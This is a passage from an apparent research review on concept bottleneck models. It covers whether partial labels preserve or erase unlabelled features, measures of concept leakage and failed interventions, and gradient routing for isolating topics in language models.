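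A second control would anchor randomly chosen examples, with the same number of labels and the same loss weights. If the labels fall on random equations, no colour is consistently labelled red, so any movement towards the anchor must be general drift. A stricter version would always label the same ten colours, chosen at random from across the cube. If the unlabelled colours then rearranged around this arbitrary group, the anchor would be creating order, but if each kept its usual neighbours, the data would be the better explanation.

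Hong and colleagues trained language models with an extra loss that pulls their representations of numbers towards a helix, a shape that researchers had found in trained models. In a model with 53 million parameters, the loss raised accuracy on unseen additions from 18% to 70%, averaged over training. As a control, they used a shuffled helix, which assigned the same points to the wrong numbers, and accuracy was worse than with no helix at all. The benefit came from how the helix arranged the numbers, not just from having an extra loss. This shows that a training loss can supply useful order, but the helix gave every number a target, so the experiment doesn't show that one anchor can arrange concepts without targets.

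The last control is to use a domain with no natural geometry. Researchers could keep the form of the equations but choose each answer at random and then keep it fixed, so that the network has to memorise a table. If the unlabelled symbols then showed some order with an anchor but not without one, that order would come from the anchor. Fraser has already trained networks on random colour names, but that removes only the clues in the spelling, because the equations still follow the cube.

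His networks with two vocabularies offer a more natural test. A developer could anchor red using only equations with colour names, and measure whether "#f00" moves towards the anchor more than "#0f0", the code for green. A person would call "#f00" the closest relative of red, but the un-anchored network stores the two separately. If "#f00" moved more, the anchor would have brought together two concepts that the network had not already placed near each other.

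## Whether training on a few labels preserves or erases unlabelled features

Fraser's transformers had to keep all 216 colours distinct because any of them could appear in the next equation. A classifier that only has to tell dogs from cats does not need to preserve the differences among dogs or among cats.

Labels for one concept could make related concepts easier to find in the representation, because the features that identify the labelled concept also help to identify others. Or they might train the network to discard whatever doesn't help to predict the label. A developer who labels a few concepts now and hopes to find others later needs to know which effect to expect, since no probe can recover a concept that training has erased.

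### Dogs, cats and fluffiness

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dogs and cats that may or may not be fluffy. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and only species is labelled. Let $y$ be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, let $s$ be 1 for fluffy animals and −1 for the others, and let the representation be $z = (ay, bs)$. The sizes of $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the network represents species and fluffiness.

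An ordinary classifier can read the species from the first coordinate, so its loss falls as $a$ grows and doesn't depend on $b$. Whether the representation keeps fluffiness then depends on minor pressures such as weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights that developers usually add. Weight decay gradually shrinks $b$ because nothing in the loss restores it. An autoencoder's loss does depend on $b$, because with $b = 0$ the decoder would have no information about how fluffy each animal is.

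Contrastive learning trains a network by pulling matching pairs of examples together and pushing other pairs apart. Xue and colleagues analyse the loss

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}[z \cdot z^+] + \mathbb{E}[(z \cdot z')^2],$$

where $z'$ is any picture and $z^+$ is a match for $z$. In the supervised version, the match is another picture of the same species. In the self-supervised version, which uses no labels, it is an altered copy of the same picture. For the example, the two losses work out as

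$$L_{\text{sup}} = a^4 - 2a^2 + b^4, \qquad L_{\text{self}} = a^4 - 2a^2 + b^4 - 2b^2.$$

The self-supervised loss is lowest at $a = b = 1$, where the network represents both features equally. The supervised loss is lowest at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so representing fluffiness at all increases the loss. Supervised training therefore encourages the network to erase fluffiness, which an ordinary classification loss allows but does not encourage.

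### Training on one feature weakens the others

Even a network with random weights carries a good deal of information about its input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used untrained networks as a baseline. They drew 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard types of image classifier on one feature at a time. The features were uncorrelated, so a label for shape gave no information about colour. They then used linear probes to test how well each feature could be read from the upper layers.

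Training made the labelled feature easier to read than in the untrained network, and the two unlabelled features harder to read. Those two could still be read with above-chance accuracy, so the classifiers had only partly suppressed them.

Hermann and Lampinen found that training on a label mostly did not strengthen a second feature correlated with it. They made the second feature match the labelled one in anywhere from 10% of images, which meant no correlation, to 90%. The second feature mostly stayed at or below its untrained level, and rose slightly above it only at 90%. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the classifiers strongly favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture, which is also the order in which probes could read them before training. The less favoured feature sometimes ended up weaker than in the untrained network.

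Another experiment used strings of 32 bits instead of images. Half the bits contained an easy feature that a single layer can compute, and the other half contained a harder one that depends on parity. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied mainly on the easy one even when that agreed only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably recover the harder feature only when the network was using it, yet they could read single input bits with about 80% accuracy even when those bits were useless for the task. The network had kept much of the information about the input bits without computing the harder feature from it. This suggests that an unlabelled concept that takes several steps to compute is at greater risk of being lost than a simple one like colour.

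### When a whole class shares one representation

In class collapse, all examples with the same label end up with the same representation, so the network can no longer distinguish subclasses. This is a known risk of the loss introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which pulls together the representations of all pictures in a class. Chen, Fu and colleagues (*Perfectly Balanced*, 2022) measured how much subclass information was lost by training networks on coarse labels, freezing them, and fitting a linear probe to finer labels.

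The table shows how often the probe predicted the right fine label. If collapse were complete, the probe could predict only one fine class per coarse class, which gives the accuracy limits in the third column.

| Images | Coarse labels in training | Limit under full collapse | Supervised contrastive | Self-supervised | Supervised, with a spreading term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Animal or vehicle | 20% | 51.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
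| MNIST, 10 digits | Below 5, or 5 and above | About 20% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 20 categories | 20% | 56.1% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 67 categories | 33.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The supervised networks lost some fine detail on every dataset, but none came close to full collapse except perhaps on TinyImageNet. The loss was worst on CIFAR-10. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having only two coarse classes, which are easier to collapse. But MNIST also had two coarse classes, and the networks lost very little detail on it, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

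The spreading term in the last column pushes pictures of the same class apart. That alone doesn't put dogs near other dogs, because the loss stays the same if a dog and a frog swap places. The method also depends on data augmentation, which trains the network to represent altered copies of a picture similarly. Without augmentation, performance fell by 35.4 percentage points.

Xue and colleagues found much more severe collapse on CIFAR-100. After they trained a network on the same 20 categories, a probe identified the fine class of only 26.1% of images, compared with 56.1% in the table. The amount of collapse seems to depend heavily on training details, which differed between the two groups. For example, Chen, Fu and colleagues added an ordinary classification loss and two techniques to reduce overfitting.

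Whether unlabelled features survive also depends on when training stops. In an experiment by Xue and colleagues, accuracy on the unlabelled fine classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy on the 20 labelled categories never fell.

Their theory partly explains this. They prove that any model which minimises the supervised loss gives all training pictures of a class the same representation, but that this needn't hold for new pictures. A linear model can use the random noise in each training picture to cancel out its fluffiness. New pictures have different noise, so their fluffiness reappears. Cancelling fluffiness this way requires large weights, however, and the minimising model with the smallest weights erases it from training and new pictures alike. Xue and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions. Espinosa Zarlenga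 relied on the same bias for the opposite purpose, expecting it to keep redundant copies of labelled concepts out of the free dimensions.

### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

Ordinary classifiers also draw the representations of a class's examples together late in training, which is called neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that much unlabelled information can survive it. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a classifier on these five labels until it made no errors on the training images.

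They then split the representations within each merged class into two clusters, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters. After they matched the clusters to the original ten classes, the classifier identified those classes in new pictures with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

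The usual measure of neural collapse can miss structure like this. It is

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class averages. The formula counts variation only along directions that separate the averages. In the example with $a = b = 1$, dogs and cats differ along one axis and fluffiness lies along the other, so the measure is exactly zero although the network represents fluffiness as strongly as species. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared distances between pictures directly. Merged classes had moved close together, but pictures from the same original class were closer still.

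Their merged labels were unusually favourable to preserving subclasses, because a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without separate features for airplanes and for dogs. With the 20 natural categories of CIFAR-100, the fine structure was weaker. Bicycles blended with motorcycles, though both stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs blended with lobsters. When the researchers merged the same 100 classes at random, the subclasses separated much better. This difference may explain why training on the labels "animal" and "vehicle" removed so much detail in the work of Chen, Fu and colleagues, although they also used a different loss.

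The result also depends on the architecture. Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks, but not in VGG networks.

### Several tasks at once

If a label preserves the features it depends on, labels for several tasks should together preserve more. Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They made artificial inputs by scrambling five hidden variables into a code with about 200 dimensions. In each task, the network classified inputs by which side of a random boundary they fell on, and the boundary depended on a mixture of all five variables.

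The researchers looked for orderly geometry, in which a rule learned in one part of the space also works elsewhere. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups using only half the range of the hidden variables, then tested it on the other half. A network trained on one task had squeezed its representation onto a single line and discarded most other information. When networks were trained on eight tasks, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on the held-out half. With nine tasks, linear regression accounted for over 80% of the variation in the variables' actual values, although the training labels recorded only which side of a boundary each input fell on.

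A simplified version of the network explains why the number of tasks matters. If $x$ holds the $D$ hidden variables, each row of the matrix $A$ defines one of $P$ tasks, and $r(x)$ is the representation, the loss for one input is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \operatorname{sign}(Ax) - W r(x) \rVert^2.$$

Training strengthens the part of $r(x)$ that determines the $P$ answers, and this part has roughly $\min(P, D)$ dimensions. Suppose one task is to report whether a heart's size plus its redness is above average, and another is to report whether its size minus its redness is. The answers vary along two directions, so the representation must encode both size and redness. Neither task strengthens the representation of a third property, such as position.

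Every hidden variable in the main experiments affected every label, which limits how far the finding applies to unlabelled concepts. Johnston and Fusi predict that animals trained on tasks involving only three of five variables would still represent the other two, but not in an orderly way. The tasks also have to follow the variables, since the orderly geometry did not appear when the researchers divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random. Adding 45 of these random tasks to 15 ordinary ones did little harm, however.

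In one of their variations, which is closer to sparse labelling, each training example had a label for only one of the tasks. The effect still appeared, but the network needed 11 tasks instead of eight to pass the classification test, and 14 instead of nine for regression.

### Adding a loss that needs the rest of the picture

The obvious protection against erasure is a second loss that depends on what the labels leave out. In the fluffiness example, giving the supervised loss a weight of $\beta$ and the self-supervised loss a weight of $1-\beta$ moves the minimum to

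$$a = 1, \qquad b = \sqrt{1-\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.8$, fluffiness is still about 45% as strong as species, even though the labels have four times the weight. When Xue and colleagues used this setting on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the fine classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%.

Training on labels can also recover features that self-supervised training alone learns poorly. Self-supervised training favours whatever most easily distinguishes one picture from another, even if it is trivial. Xue and colleagues showed this by adding a random code to each MNIST picture. Digits could then be classified from a self-supervised network's representation with only 61.2% accuracy, but giving digit labels half the weight in the loss raised this to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100 with a similar code, the combined loss did better on both coarse and fine classes than either loss alone.

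*On Nonparametric Guidance for Learning Autoencoder Representations* (Snoek, Adams and Larochelle, 2011) combined reconstruction with labels, using an adjustable weight to balance them, and applied the label term only to a projection of the representation. Chen, Fu and colleagues instead trained a separate autoencoder on both reconstruction and coarse labels, then placed its representation beside the contrastive one. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on the fine classes from 51.8% to 71.7%, but the autoencoder reached 71.4% by itself. The added dimensions supplied the missing detail, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction would have stopped the labels from erasing that detail in the original dimensions.

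Another comparison is better evidence that labels can bring out related structure. On average, a generic autoencoder did 30.0 percentage points worse on the fine classes than the one that also used class information. Reconstruction presumably kept the details in both, but the coarse labels helped put them in a form that a linear probe could decode.

Comparisons of trained networks suggest the same. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2023) compared ten versions of one architecture, three supervised and seven self-supervised, using pictures of objects that varied in size, position and rotation. The supervised networks compressed each object's representations more, while the self-supervised ones arranged different objects' representations more similarly. This similarity was associated with lower error when a linear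 model estimated an object's viewing conditions.

Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, tracked a self-supervised network as they fine-tuned it to classify images. The variance along successive directions of the representation followed a power law before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Their theory predicts that variance drops sharply after the directions the task needs, because the network suppresses other factors. However, they measured variance and did not probe for particular features, and Yang and colleagues' clusters show that a direction with little variance can still separate classes almost perfectly.

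Even features that training erases may be recoverable in practice. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports that its networks did as well as self-supervised ones after fine-tuning on 12 other image datasets. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it can restore features that a probe on the frozen network would miss. This helps a developer who has new labels, but it doesn't help someone who wants to inspect the network as it is.

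### Losses that shape the concept layer

Some concept bottlenecks use additional losses to organise the layer from which the model predicts its concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, added two. The first trains that layer to predict the final answer directly as well, so it keeps information that the labelled concepts lack. The second, the concept orthogonal loss, is

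$$L_{\text{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2|,$$

where $d_1$ is the cosine similarity between pictures that agree on a concept and $d_2$ is the similarity between pictures that disagree on it, taken over all concepts and pairs in a batch.

On the bird photographs, the second loss raised the concept accuracy of a joint bottleneck from 93.2% to 96.4%. With both losses, the model identified the species correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the joint bottleneck and 82.3% for an ordinary network.

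Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou did not test unlabelled concepts, but the formula suggests that the two losses affect them in opposite ways. If species is the only labelled concept, the orthogonal loss reaches its minimum when all dogs share one direction and all cats share another at right angles to it, so these directions cannot also encode differences in fluffiness within a species. With many labelled concepts, the pulls partly conflict, but two birds with identical labels are still only pulled together, however much they differ otherwise. The loss for the final answer counteracts this only for features that help identify the species.

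### Which conditions favour preservation

| Condition | When unlabelled features tend to survive | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the label loss | Another loss keeps some of the weight | Xue and colleagues and Chen, Fu and colleagues tested this for contrastive losses |
| Reconstruction or self-supervision | The second loss depends on the feature | Good for self-supervision; indirect for reconstruction |
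| Number of tasks | Together, the tasks depend on the feature | Johnston and Fusi tested this mainly on artificial inputs |
| Correlation with the label | The correlation is very strong | Hermann and Lampinen tested this on simple images |
| Similarity within a class | The subclasses look different | Yang and colleagues compared natural and random groupings |

By these standards, the colour autoencoders of Fraser and Wielopolski were well protected against losing unlabelled features. Their anchor loss also pulls labelled examples together, but it applied to only about one example in a thousand, and the network had to reconstruct every colour. A bottleneck that predicts a single yes-or-no answer from a few concepts has neither safeguard.

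The share of examples with labels is the condition most relevant to anchoring, but it is also the least explored. In most of these experiments every training picture had a label, so they show how a representation changes under constant pressure to discard information. A useful test would be to train classifiers with the same anchor on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the relevant examples, with and without reconstruction, and probe for the same unlabelled features each time. Training would need to continue well past the point where the classifier stops making errors, because Xue and colleagues' network lost its fine distinctions only after it had learned them.

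## Whether measured leakage predicts misleading explanations and failed interventions

Critics of concept bottlenecks worry most about unlabelled features that the network stores in the labelled dimensions. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. Its concepts, such as tumour grade, describe the tissue sample, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the tumour-grade dimension also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

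Espinosa Zarlenga considers much of the evidence that leakage causes harm inconclusive, and argues that researchers must define interpretability before they can test claims about it. To settle the dispute, researchers need a measure of leakage and evidence that this measure predicts what happens when people read or correct a model's concepts.

### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues propose one score for each form of leakage. For a true concept $c_i$, its learned representation $\hat c_i$ and the answer $y$, the scores are

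$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)},$$

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\}, \qquad N(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

CTL stands for concept-task leakage and ICL for interconcept leakage. Each score subtracts the value that the true concepts would give. Negative differences are set to zero because they indicate a poorly learned concept. Dividing by the entropy $H$, the total uncertainty about a variable, is meant to keep the scores between 0 and 1. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

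In the two-coin example, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The concept's outputs carry the whole bit and the concept's true value carries none, so the CTL score is at its maximum of 1 even though every concept prediction is correct.

The ICL score is harder to interpret. It compares two learned representations, so two dimensions that both leak the answer will score as leaking into each other. Its upper limit also depends on the entropy of the learned outputs. When those outputs are continuous, their entropy has no natural scale, so the score depends partly on the estimation method.

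### How well the scores predict failed interventions

Parisini and colleagues compared the leakage scores with the accuracy lost when an expert corrects every concept. They measured this loss by giving the true concepts to a model's final predictor and comparing its accuracy with that of a new predictor trained on those concepts.

The first test compared pairs of models that looked equally good by ordinary measures. On Shapes3D, two jointly trained bottleneck models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When given the true concepts instead of their own predictions, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 percentage points below the new predictor. The leakage scores distinguished the two models in this pair and in two other pairs.

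The table shows how strongly three scores correlated with the lost accuracy across bottlenecks with different concept encodings and concept-loss weights. The last column is for an older purity score, described below. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for weakly related concepts and the second for strongly related ones.

| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | 0.75, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.27 |
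| dSprites | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| Shapes3D | 0.84, 0.79 | 0.86, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets, which is good evidence that leakage and failed interventions tend to occur together in ordinary bottlenecks. But CTL accounts for only about half of the variation in lost accuracy for birds and a quarter for skin lesions. All three scores were also worse predictors when the concepts were strongly related, as they often are in practice.

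The correlation doesn't show that leakage caused the losses, because a weak concept loss increases leakage and may also make a model respond badly to corrections in other ways. The tests also assume that an expert corrects every concept, but Verghese and colleagues found that correcting only some concepts could do harm even when correcting all of them did not.

### What makes a bottleneck leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to compare four causes of leakage, two of which were a weak concept loss and encodings that can hold more information than the labels need. Strengthening the concept loss reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and beyond a weight of about 10, leakage could rise again or the model could fail to learn the task. Unbounded concept outputs leaked more than probabilities, and a stronger concept loss reduced their leakage less.

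Incomplete concept sets increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The fourth cause, a linear final predictor, can increase leakage even when the concept set is complete. Developers often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights, but it can't compute every rule. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor can be right in at most three of the four cases. The concept dimensions can compensate by encoding part of the rule, which makes them harder to trust. Linear predictors leaked more on nonlinear tasks in seven of nine comparisons.

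Their advice is stricter than Espinosa Zarlenga's. They conclude that a task doesn't suit a concept-based model if no predictor can do it well from the true concepts and nobody can supply more labels.

### Concept embeddings can respond well for the wrong reason

Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector. Because the bias in information estimates depends on the number of dimensions, Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no label from the estimate for a vector, so they compared the raw estimates across models.

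The models' task accuracy tracked how much information their vectors carried about the answer, and the accuracy of their concept predictions did not matter. As concept supervision increased, leakage disappeared from the predicted probabilities, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts, which Parisini and colleagues call interconcept leakage. Some of this leakage may be legitimate, because a vector that encodes its own concept better also carries more information about any correlated concept. The raw amounts don't correct for this.

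They also found a new form of leakage, called alignment leakage. The random corrections during training always select the vector that matches the true label, such as the one for "white wings". The model can therefore put more information about the species in the matching vector, so a correction supplies clues to the species beyond the wing colour. The effect appeared on the bird photographs and the toy data, but not on the other three datasets.

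This complicates the defence of leakage, because a good response to corrections is one of Espinosa Zarlenga's main measures of a sound model. Parisini and colleagues argue that a bad response proves leakage but that a good one doesn't rule it out. However, a bad response doesn't always prove leakage. In Verghese and colleagues' constructed example, both leakage scores are zero because the labelled dimension holds no extra information, yet correcting it makes the predictions much worse.

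### Other measures give different verdicts

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, introduced two earlier scores. The oracle impurity score uses a small network for every pair of concepts, trained to predict one concept from the other's learned representation. It compares the resulting AUCs with those obtained by predicting from the other concept's true labels. The niche impurity score is meant to detect information spread over several dimensions. It measures how well a concept can be predicted without the dimensions most closely tied to it, so 0.5 means that the remaining dimensions hold no useful information about the concept.

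Parisini and colleagues define leakage so that hard bottlenecks can't leak, but they found that both scores were well above their ideal values on these models. The oracle score also varied so much between repeated evaluations that it often couldn't rank two models. Neither score measures information about the final answer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* nevertheless uses both to evaluate concept quality.

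*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* treats all the concepts together and measures

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

the information that the learned concepts add for someone who already has the true ones. Two classifiers estimate it, one predicting the answer from the true concepts and the other from both sets. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates usually rose and fell as they should. Some came out negative in the smallest datasets, which is impossible for the true quantity.

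Three invented cases show how much the measures can differ. All three have two independent concepts, each present half the time, and an answer that is "yes" half the time. The answer is unrelated to the concepts in the first two cases, and in the third it is "yes" when exactly one concept is present.

| What the dimensions encode | CTL | ICL | Information added to the true concepts | Oracle impurity |
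|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each encodes its concept and the answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each encodes its concept, and the two jointly reveal the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| The first encodes its concept and the answer, the second only its concept | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

For the second case, suppose the first dimension also records whether the background is light, and the second records whether the background is light or the answer is "yes", but not both. Neither record alone reveals the answer, but together they determine it. A linear final predictor couldn't use this code, but a more flexible one could.

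In the third case, the concept set is complete, meaning that the true concepts determine the answer. No representation can then add information about the answer, so the joint measure is zero however mixed the dimensions are. The Shapes3D model that fell 67 points short had a complete concept set, so the joint measure would not have predicted its shortfall.

All these measures compare a model's outputs with labels on the data at hand, and none checks which part of the image an output depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) varied the depth of networks trained on images of two objects. Both impurity scores indicated that the concepts were clean, but altering the images showed that some networks depended much more than others on areas outside the region relevant to the concept. A person who read the concept as describing one object could be misled when the other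 object changed.

### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

The clearest example of false reassurance comes from a synthetic benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated images of two types of fictional robots, "Glorps" and "Drents". They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew exactly which concepts were missing.

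One important concept was whether the feet were pointy or flat. In the experiment with the leakage scores, the models had labels only for six foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had shapes that never appeared in training. Even with every listed concept corrected, an ordinary bottleneck identified only 77% of the robots with unseen foot shapes, compared with 92% of the others.

The researchers computed the leakage scores for one training run of each design. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

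| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy, no corrections | Up to one correction | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

The energy-based model learns how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer directly from the image, without using its concept outputs. Those outputs therefore don't need to carry extra information, which is why the model had the lowest leakage. They may describe the robot accurately, but they would mislead anyone who took them as the reasons for the prediction.

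A low leakage score shows at most that the scored dimensions hold little extra information. The model's answer may not depend on those dimensions, so explanations based on them could still mislead. A hybrid bottleneck could score well if only its labelled dimensions were tested, even if its answers depended mostly on the unlabelled ones.

Interventions can fail for reasons other than leakage. The images were too small for the models to detect whether a robot had knees, and the probabilistic bottleneck learned nearly identical vectors for "knees" and "no knees", so correcting that concept did little. Corrections from a simulated expert and from a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the ordinary bottleneck achieved 42% of the possible gain with the expert's corrections and 11% with the language model's. The language model's errors were concentrated on the knees.

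### Rounding, revealing and shuffling the concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test that can detect both leakage and a bypass. They replaced a model's concept outputs with its own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". This adds no information, so any loss of accuracy must come from the replacement.

With the six foot-shape labels, the concept embedding model lost 18.0 percentage points on the robots selected for correction when given its own answers and gained 9.3 points when given the true ones. The ordinary bottleneck lost nothing when given its own answers. A bottleneck whose concepts a language model had chosen and an image-and-text model had labelled lost 7.8 points with either set of answers, so the damage came from overwriting the original values.

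Skirzyński and colleagues attribute such losses to leaked information in the original outputs. That is plausible, but the final predictor may also perform badly because it rarely received such extreme values in training. They found a similar problem with photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a bottleneck with human labels, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for one with automatic labels. Each result comes from a single training run.

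In his November 2026 paper on latent-class bottlenecks, Park added a test that retrains the model after giving each image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer describe the image. If a model depends on meaningful concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance.

On CIFAR-100, Park's model and an ordinary hard bottleneck both fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance for 100 classes. A bottleneck with continuous concept scores still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the original labels. Park also tested each model with all its predicted concepts replaced by the true ones. This raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1% but sharply reduced the continuous bottleneck's accuracy.

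The energy-based model would probably fail the shuffled-label test, because it can predict from the image regardless of its concept labels. But any hybrid with enough free dimensions would fail too, including one that responds well to corrections. Defenders of leakage reject the test's assumption that accuracy should come only from named concepts. The test also measures a retrained model, so it shows what a design can do without meaningful labels, not how the original model uses them.

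### Three meanings of interpretability

Some of the disagreement arises because "interpretable" can mean that a concept's value means what its name suggests, that the named concepts account for the model's answer, or that correcting concept values improves the answer. Leakage affects each of these properties differently.

| Model | Values mean what they say | Concepts account for the answer | Corrections work |
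|---|---|---|---|
| Two-coin bottleneck | No | No | No |
| Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid with 500 free dimensions | Concepts are accurate; purity not established | Only partly | Yes, in his tests |
| Verghese and colleagues' constructed example | Yes, apart from random errors | No | No |
| Energy-based model, before any correction | Largely, by its scores | No | Only after several corrections |

Leakage into a labelled dimension undermines the first meaning. If "white wings" has the value 0.8 partly because the bird is an albatross, that value is no longer just the model's estimate that the wings are white. Critics are right about this even if the model is accurate and responds well to corrections.

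The second depends on whether the final predictor uses anything besides the named concepts. Information in the free dimensions can determine most of the answer even when each labelled value is pure.

Whether corrections work depends on how the final predictor combines its inputs. Measured leakage is a useful warning in ordinary bottlenecks but a poor guide to designs with vectors, free dimensions or a direct path from the image.

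A middle position is to allow concept-task leakage where it is useful but treat interconcept leakage as always undesirable. This makes sense if every concept involved has its own dimension. If the "black wings" dimension also encodes whether the crown is black, correcting the crown dimension leaves the old crown value in the wing dimension, where it can still influence the answer.

Parisini and colleagues suggest that a second copy can help the model when it predicts the first one badly. But a model can get much of this benefit without storing copies. Park's model learns which concepts tend to occur together and updates the others whenever someone corrects one. After five corrections it identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 76.8% for a hard bottleneck that treats concepts separately. This supports the middle position, but the ICL score can't be used to enforce it, because the score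 also rises when two dimensions leak the same answer.

### Asking people to predict the model

Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability suggests a more direct test. If a model is interpretable to someone, that person should be able to predict its output from its concepts.

The robot benchmark would suit such an experiment because nobody has prior knowledge of Glorps and Drents. With birds, an expert could recognise the species and so predict an accurate model's answer without using its explanation. Participants would receive the concept values and the weights of the final predictor, but not the image. They would predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong, and how it would change if someone corrected a particular concept. They would do this first for familiar robots and then for robots with new foot shapes or noisy images.

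Researchers would need to vary leakage separately from the completeness of the concept set. They could train models matched for accuracy on complete and incomplete sets, with several levels of leakage for each. Giving a simple program the same information and prediction task as the human participants would show how many mistakes came from the explanation and how many from human error.

If people made more mistakes with leakier models even when the concepts were the same, especially on unfamiliar images, the critics would have the evidence they need. If mistakes depended only on which concepts were missing, Espinosa Zarlenga would be right to blame incomplete labels. People might also be good at predicting the effects of corrections but bad at predicting the model's original answers. Leaky models would then suit experts who want to correct a prediction, but not anyone who needs to know why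 the model made it.

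## Whether partial labels gather a whole concept in language models

Most of the evidence on partial labels so far comes from small networks and from concepts with clear boundaries, such as the size of a heart or the colour of a wing. Researchers could write an exact rule for the invented robot category "Glorp", but nobody can write one for biology, which overlaps with medicine and chemistry and appears in news stories and cookbooks. How useful partial labels are for large language models depends on whether labelling some examples of a broad concept can gather the rest into one part of the representation.

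The question matters most to developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge. If they discarded every document labelled as dangerous before training, the model would still learn from the dangerous documents that nobody labelled. If training with the labelled documents caused the model to store what it learns from both groups in a known part of the network, deleting that part would remove both.

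### Using labels to choose where a network learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses labels to choose which part of the network learns from an example, rather than to set the value of a dimension.

The developer first reserves a region of the network, such as a few neurons in several layers. Every example passes through the whole network as usual, but if it has the topic's label, a mask blocks its gradient in the chosen layers everywhere outside the reserved region. Examples without the label train the whole network. After training, the developer can delete the region.

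If $a$ is the list of values that a layer computes, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the layer passes on

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask changes where the network learns without changing its output.

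### Why unlabelled examples might use the same region

Cloud and colleagues found that the region often learned more than the labelled examples covered, an effect they call absorption. Their explanation is that training on the labelled examples creates features in the region that are useful for a broader topic. Because the region is also active on unlabelled examples, those features improve predictions on them too. This leaves little error to train the rest of the network to learn the same features.

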